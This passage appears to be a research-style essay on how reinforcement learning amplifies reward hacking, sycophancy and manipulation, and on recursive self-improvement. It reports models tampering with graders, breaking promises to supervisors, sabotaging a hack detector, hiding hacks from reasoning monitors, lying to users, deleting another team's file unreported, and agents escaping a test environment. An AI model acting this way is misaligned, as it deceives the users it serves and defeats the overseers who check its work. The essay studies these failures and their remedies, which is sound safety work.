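Dividing both sides by xᵢ, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) does, gives

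d ln xᵢ/dt = fᵢ − f̄

so the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its excess fitness. For a model in training, the types are behaviours and the fitness is the average reward. The resemblance is more than an analogy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some learning rules turn into exactly this equation as their steps shrink towards zero. It also pairs the bonus for randomness that developers sometimes add to a reward with mutation in biology, since both keep rare types from dying out.

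In our example, the logarithm of the odds of hacking grows by 1 − s = 0.5 per unit of time under the replicator equation, and by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per round under the retraining rule. These rates are similar, but they differ widely when success is rare. Suppose a hack works 2% of the time and honest work 1%. Retraining on successes still doubles the odds of hacking every round, because growth under that rule depends on the ratio of the success rates. Under the replicator equation it depends on their difference, so doubling takes about 69 units of time. If we divide the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, doubling takes about seven units. So the choice of algorithm affects how quickly a hack spreads, even when the rewards are the same.

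For two behaviours whose rewards stay constant, solving the replicator equation gives a forecast of how common each will be after reinforcement learning:

odds after = odds before × e^(difference in reward × amount of training)

This is the retraining rule with a different growth factor. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for coding and other agentic work that produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. At that scale, a behaviour that occurs in one rollout in a million would appear about 100 times.

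A forecast like this takes the advantage as given. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, examines what produces it. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace qualitative arguments about which traits training favours with measurements that people on both sides can check.

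The retraining rule already shows why the source of an advantage matters. If a share x of attempts have some trait, and those attempts earn an average reward f while all attempts together earn f̄, one round changes the share by

x(f − f̄) / f̄

The numerator is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward, so a trait that tends to accompany success can spread even if it doesn't cause that success. For example, reasoning about the grader could spread if a model happens to do it on the attempts where it also works most carefully.

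*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see one way this could happen, suppose training lasts 20 rounds and a model can learn two kinds of cheating: a trick that works in a single environment, and a general habit of working out what the grader checks. Each one's odds relative to honest work double in every round where it raises the score. The trick starts out 100 times as common as the habit. If there is only one environment, both double 20 times and the trick stays 100 times as common. If there are ten environments with two rounds each, the trick doubles only twice while the habit still doubles 20 times, so the habit ends up about 2,600 times as common as the trick.

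This example assumes that the habit carries over perfectly between environments. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare. A plot of the variety needed against the starting probability is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Developers usually add variety to make a model's skills more general, and these toy models suggest that it can also make cheating more general.

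Starting frequencies matter in all of these calculations. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the pattern "rich-get-richer" and highlights the model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. A small change at that point in how often a behaviour occurs may decide which of two equally rewarding strategies becomes dominant.

*SimHack* (2026) presents a method for forecasting when reward hacking will become detectable. The method fits an update rule to earlier training runs, measures how often the new model shows each kind of behaviour on each prompt, and then simulates training many times from those frequencies. The rule multiplies the current frequencies by one set of factors and adds a second set of terms, so behaviour on one prompt can influence behaviour on others, and a behaviour that starts at zero can still appear. The simulations produce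 a range of possible onset times. These forecasts depend on the new run resembling the earlier ones, and they can't include a hack that nobody has thought to look for.

### Does the model learn a trick, or learn to seek reward?

A model that has learned a few tricks stops benefiting from them when the tests change, but one that has learned to work out what its grader rewards will look for new ones. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that shares their aims, so developers can't use ordinary tests to tell the two apart.

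Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs. The method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model. Fine-tune one on invented documents saying that the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership or its users prefer another. Fine-tune the other copy on documents saying the reverse.
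2. Give both copies the same task, without mentioning the grader's preference.
3. Compare what they do. The larger the difference in the grader's favour, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The researchers didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test.

They applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only for capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise:

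| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in close to 87% of cases before it was fine-tuned on the documents. Fine-tuning on documents that describe a grader rewarding finishing made little difference, while documents that describe a grader rewarding honesty removed most of the dishonesty. The model could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected to score well.

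Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint was just more easily influenced by documents in general, using 14 coding tests and three harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. The difference between the copies stayed flat or changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other. This supports the idea that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between tests and all the checkpoints came from one run.

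A separate experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The difference between the two models was this training, so the result strengthens the case from the o3 checkpoints that hacking makes a model more reward-seeking.

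Some of this behaviour was visible in the models' written reasoning. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. On tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any open reasoning about the grader.

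These results concern unreleased checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how o3 treated its users. They also may not carry over easily to newer models. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could recognise the conflict between grader and user as a test, and then wrote code in the style users preferred.

### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to hack coding tests can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. They gave a pretrained model documents describing several hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be hacked. One hack made a program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

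The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests for other misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded, including deception and cooperation with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misalignment remained on agentic tasks.

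The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so training that strengthens cheating also strengthens those other traits. One remedy based on this explanation is *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked on over 99% of the tasks, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. When the instructions permit the hack, it is no longer a sign of bad character, so training on it has less effect on how the model behaves elsewhere.

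Inoculation prompting therefore limits the damage from a hack without removing the hack. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues also made the hacks easy to find by describing them in advance. Their experiment shows what can happen once a model hacks often, but not how often a model would discover the hacks by itself.

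### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Models often write about a hack before carrying it out, so an obvious response is to penalise reasoning that mentions one. But the penalty also gives an advantage to hacks the model carries out without mentioning.

Silent hacks, which the model doesn't mention, can then spread even if it never decides to hide anything, because the penalty reduces open hacks faster than it reduces hacking overall. Suppose that one hack in ten is silent at first, and that the penalty halves the average reward of the open ones. The odds of a silent hack against an open one then double each round, from 1 to 9 at the start to 16 to 9 after four rounds, when 64% of the hacks are silent.

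A developer who does not reward or penalise the model's reasoning can still read it to find hacks, then fix the tasks that allowed them. Penalising hacks by checking what the model did encourages the model to leave them out of its reasoning less directly than penalising the reasoning would. It still encourages this to some extent if the checker relies on the reasoning to notice hacks.

### Hacks can spread without retraining

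Agents that can read each other's work may learn a hack from the context, with no change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built from six frontier models. Each agent could see a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

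Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test as they worked together to find ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents should have been isolated from each other. Some escaped the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

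If the agents' attempts also become training data, this kind of spread can amplify a hack faster than the amplification calculation predicts. One agent's rare discovery can become common within a single round, before any update to the weights, which skips the slow early growth that normally delays a hack.

### How often current models cheat

The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting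 it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but these margins can't explain a gap between 1% and 60%.

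Among leading models, the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and models from the same developer differ greatly. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. Some of the most capable models have low rates, so a very capable model need not cheat often on tasks like these. We can't tell from these rates what caused the differences, because the models vary in their data, rewards, safety training and much else.

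The rates also depend on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. peralice then took one environment built to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Fable 5.2 also sometimes hid what it had done by saying that its solutions used different numbers from the ones in its code.

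Automatic detection misses some cheating too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to read the full record of each attempt, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

Models seem to cheat especially often on cybersecurity tasks, perhaps because the skills these tasks test are also useful for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 such tasks. With ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. If a training run had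 rewarded every pass, more than a third of the rewarded attempts would have been cheats, compared with 1% in the amplification example.

Training can amplify even the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, a hack that always works would grow from 0.8% of attempts to more than half after seven rounds. A model's current cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to its rate after more training on tasks that reward cheating.

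### Changing the reward or the environment

Whether a hack spreads depends on whether it earns more than honest work, and developers can change both sides of that comparison. Suppose a judge catches a hack with probability c and reduces its reward to zero. The hack then earns 1 − c on average, so it loses ground if

c > 1 − s

On tasks where honest work succeeds half the time, the judge has to catch more than half of the hacks. Where honest work succeeds only one time in ten, it has to catch more than 90%. If a caught hack instead costs k points, the condition becomes

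c > (1 − s) / (1 + k)

and with k = 1 the two thresholds fall to 25% and 45%. Easier tasks help for the same reason. These averages treat all hacks alike, however. If the judge always misses one type, that type keeps its full advantage and spreads, even when the judge catches nearly everything else.

Developers can also change the environment so that certain hacks don't work. They can run the grader in a separate environment, where the model can't tamper with it, or remove the real fix from a coding task's project history so that the model can't copy it. This is more reliable than catching hacks afterwards, but it protects only against hacks that the developers anticipated.

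How a reward combines its parts also matters. In the run that *What Broke & Why* describes, the model could earn points for good-looking behaviour even when its answer was wrong. Suppose half the reward is for a correct answer and half for behaviour. A model that is right 27% of the time and earns 60% of the behaviour points scores 0.44, while one that is right 20% of the time but earns 80% of those points scores 0.50, so the less accurate model scores higher. If the behaviour points count only when the answer is right, the scores become 0.22 and 0.18, and the more accurate model scores higher. But a model that is nearly always wrong then gets almost no reward, so it has less to learn from.

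Instructions can reduce cheating without retraining, though less reliably. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A training loop that rewarded the remaining cheating would make it more common.

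## Training on the reactions of users

A company with a model in use gets a constant supply of reactions to it. People keep or delete the code it wrote, click a thumbs-up, complain, or stop coming back. Training on those reactions closes a loop that runs through people:

1. Deploy the current model.
2. Record how users react to its responses.
3. Turn the reactions into rewards.
4. Update the weights.
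5. Deploy the new version, and go back to step 2.

Users need the answers they ask for, unlike the people hired to compare answers for InstructGPT, so their reactions can show whether a response was useful. But their reactions also depend on what they like to hear. Users often see only part of what the model did, and they usually react before they know how its advice turned out. The model also has some information about who will score it, because that person wrote the prompt.

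### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that edits code and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on what users do next. The editor records their responses to Composer's work, and the training system turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. The new version must then pass a set of tests for significant regressions, including Cursor's own benchmark. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

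Fast training cycles keep the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that users are reacting to the current model or a recent version of it. Training on user reactions is already hard because the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch of them. Reactions to an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model. Releasing a version and collecting the next round of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions.

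For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures about its own product, without sample sizes or margins of error. They come from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions over the same period, so a general change in how people use the editor is unlikely to explain them. But the training loop probably rewards something close to edits staying in the code. A gain on that measure shows that training increased what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

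### What real users add

Coding models mostly practise in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues think this has worked very well. The weak point is the simulated user, because a person is much harder to imitate than a computer, and a model playing the user will get some things wrong. Training on real use removes that error.

Training in the product also prevents a model from learning behavior specific to simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

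Training on real use can also teach a model the habits of one organisation or one type of work. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will arrive less often but be more informative, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Simulated tasks are still important. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

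### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, so it never got a negative reward for failing.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call is discarded and scores 0. If the model succeeds with probability p, a genuine attempt scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below a half. On a task that the model gets right 30% of the time, trying scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores higher. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then scores −1, so trying is always at least as good.

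The other hack was harder to remove. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. A question also earns 0 in our example, but questions shouldn't all count as failures, because some requests are unclear. The reward set no limit on asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. Counting how often a model acts doesn't show whether it has improved, as Tab did by acting less, or is avoiding being scored on risky edits, as Composer did.

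Jackson and colleagues argue that users make such hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where bad code tends to fail in front of the person who asked for it. But it depends on somebody noticing, and people don't always object to a response that is bad for them.

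### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 5 points below a frank one, and three changes to the training each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. The frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three it loses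 by a point, and training starts to favour flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users liked the new version. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they were also more likely to come back to it daily. The only warning came from people who tried the model by hand. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. Those results were a poor check on sycophancy, since the A/B test measured much the same approval that the new reward had taught the model to seek.

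OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic.

In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company then promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

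Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how much harm the new reward did, especially since the withdrawn update was in use for only a few days. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside specialists judged it safer. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company that removes thumbs-up clicks from the reward can still reintroduce the same preference when it decides which version to keep.

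### What people reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models to earn Love reactions, the hearts that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

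| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is uncertain even with a million prompts per version. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

Satisfied people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was therefore twice as likely as average to have one, even though saying goodbye doesn't make anyone satisfied. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship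 support and casual chat.

Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable, because its average score across ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users. But none of those models had trained on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A measure that ranks such models well can still be a bad training target. Han and colleagues ran only one pass of the loop. A second reward model, trained on reactions to the new versions, might have corrected the goodbyes if users disliked them.

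Users can only correct problems they notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to label conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the user might form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, or about one in 1,300. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with each of the three kinds of risk received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

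Users' ratings depended heavily on whether they saw the harm. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief still scored above average, while those in which people had followed the AI's advice and acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, scored far below it. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to encourage conversations that leave users with false beliefs, even as it discouraged advice they regret.

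This evidence is observational. Users who give a thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different response. A reward model's preferences can also differ from those of users. Sharma and colleagues had a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones. Picking from more responses did not much change how often the chosen response was disempowering.

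### How a model can single out the users who reward manipulation

Testing how badly a model behaves after many rounds of optimising real people's ratings would be expensive and possibly unethical, so *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the model trained on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative examples. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

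In one setting, people told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling or drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and gave the model low ratings when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the gamblers and told customers that their failed bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

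Since these users rewarded harm by design, that result mostly confirms that the training worked. The more surprising one came when only 2% of the therapist's clients were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those clients and gave everyone else sound advice. Some invented ratings show why:

| What the model does | Rating from the gameable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
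|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Targeting raises the average by just 0.08, which a company could easily miss. With a gameable user, however, encouragement earns 4 points more than sound advice, and training responds to that difference. If gameable users are rarer, the model encounters them less often, but it learns the same thing from each encounter.

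To target gameable users, the model needs some way to recognise them. In the main experiment, the users' profiles described some people as easily led and others as independent. Williams and colleagues then tried profiles that differed only in favourite colour: red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gameable users in the main experiment, perhaps because words like "gullible" had made its behaviour more cautious there.

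They also removed every difference from the opening message and made half of the users gameable, so that the model could learn who was who only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Some mistakes are worth making under this reward. With the ratings in the table, if the chance that a user is gameable is q, encouragement pays when

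9q + 2(1 − q) > 5q + 7(1 − q)

or when q is above 5/9. A model that is only 60% sure will still do better by encouraging the user, and will harm some people who never rewarded it.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in general safety data made little difference, even when it supplied up to 75% of the training examples. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, but unevenly. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, so training kept rewarding it.

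Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem too. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the test questions contained nothing that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data sometimes improved the scores without making the model safer with gameable users.

Williams and colleagues show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but their study was a simulation, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice. Real people rate few replies, and less consistently than a language model does, which should make it harder for a model to learn to target small groups. But even a small share of users can be a lot of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

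### Changing the users instead of serving them

A model can also raise its score by altering who its users are or what they want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, defining it as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Performative prediction describes the same kind of shift, but Krueger and colleagues also ask whether training gives the learner an incentive to cause it.

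Suppose a news site predicts what people will click. Half of its readers are partisans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are moderates, at 60%. Its accuracy is 75%. If inflammatory headlines drive away half of the moderates, accuracy becomes

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) / 0.75 = 80%

although it predicts no individual reader any better. The site could get a similar gain by keeping the moderates and making them more partisan. Such shifts aren't always bad: a collision warning that makes drivers brake also changes its own data, and that is its purpose.

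Many learners never pursue these gains, because each update looks only at the immediate result. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case, and they built a small game to find out what reveals it. An agent plays repeatedly against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperating represents giving up immediate reward to cause a change that increases later reward, which is behavior the designers don't want here. Agents trained with the simplest method, using only immediate reward, defected as intended.

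Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of selection. They trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large groups, the agents often learned to cooperate, though the reward was unchanged. Agents that happened to cooperate made their own next rounds easier, and so survived. On a toy news site, the same selection raised accuracy faster and moved readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the site so that recommendations changed its readers, so the experiment measures only how much selection added.

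As a remedy, they rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that when one agent improved its surroundings, another got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most versions of the game, but it didn't work well on the news site.

Product teams also select among versions of a model after training. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one people return to most is choosing based on how users behave over days, even if each training step scored a single reply. OpenAI chose its April update this way. A version that made people more dependent on it would have an advantage in such a test, and the advantage could grow the longer the test ran. Limiting the reward to one reply at a time therefore doesn't remove the incentive to change users.

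### When the weights are frozen

A deployed model can enter a similar loop without further training. It acts on the world, the results come back in its prompt, and it adjusts its next action to do better on its objective, with harmful side effects. Pan and colleagues named this in-context reward hacking in 2024.

Suppose an agent has to get replies to a company's posts online, and its prompt lists the earlier posts with their reply counts. A polite post got 10 replies and a rude one got 40. The agent writes another rude post, which gets 60 and is added to the list. After a few weeks, nearly every successful example in the prompt is rude, and the next post has to be ruder to beat them. The same model would pass a safety test in which it wrote a single post with no history in its prompt.

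Clearing the history stops the escalation, unless the company has since trained the model on its most successful posts.

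## AI agents that improve AI agents

When a model trains on its own answers, people usually still write the code that runs the training. An AI agent can rewrite that code too. It can also rewrite its own *harness*, the code around a model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools and memory, and its rules for what to try next. The loop is the same in both cases:

1. An agent proposes a change to an agent's code or to a training procedure.
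2. The changed version runs on a set of tasks and gets a score.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the change stays.
4. The next proposal starts from the best version.

Changing a harness doesn't change the model's weights, so a round of improvement may take only hours. Testing a new training procedure can take longer because it requires training a model. The automated training system A-Evolve-Training, for example, ran for several weeks.

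Self-improvement is recursive in the strong sense when each gain makes the next one easier, because the improved agent is also a better improver. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine of this kind would set off an "intelligence explosion". Repeated improvement isn't recursive in this sense if the same unchanged agent makes every proposal, because only the product gets better. The survey by Chen and colleagues makes a related distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the machinery of improvement or the criteria for success. Nearly all the papers in the survey study the bounded kind.

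### The gain ratio

Suppose the first round improves a system by g, and each later gain is r times the one before it. After n rounds the total gain is

g + rg + r²g + … + rⁿ⁻¹g = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

if r is not exactly 1. When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). When r is 1 the total is ng, which grows without limit at a steady pace, and when r is above 1 it grows exponentially. With a first gain of 10 units:

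| Gain ratio r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 573 | None |

After five rounds, the totals for 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are still close enough that measurement noise could easily hide the differences. They become obvious only after the loop has run for a long time.

The formula assumes that r stays constant. If the gains were instead 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each would be smaller than the last but the total would still grow without limit, though after 1,000 rounds it would be only 7.5 times the first gain. The choice of scale also matters, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so gains in that score have to shrink eventually, even if the agent is improving faster than ever. The amount of research an agent gets done on a fixed budget has no such ceiling.

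A laboratory's progress could also accelerate while its total gain approaches a ceiling, because the ratio r compares gains per round rather than per month. Suppose r is 0.9 and each round takes 0.8 times as long as the last. Progress per month then speeds up by 12.5% with every round (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125), but the total gain can't exceed ten times the first round's gain.

### What it would take to measure r

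We can split r into two factors. The improved agent may be better at finding improvements, but the easiest ones have already been found. If it is 1.2 times as good at finding improvements, and the remaining improvements are 0.7 times as large, then r = 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84.

Researchers would measure the agent's skill as an improver by starting the old and new agents on the same system with the same budget and comparing the gains. They would measure how much harder the search has become by having one unchanged agent improve both the old system and the new one. Both experiments need many repetitions because luck affects every run, and the results should come from tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Even then, one generation gives only one value of r, which may not hold for the next.

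Compute and experiment time may keep r low. However quickly an agent thinks of a change, testing it can still take hours of computing. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

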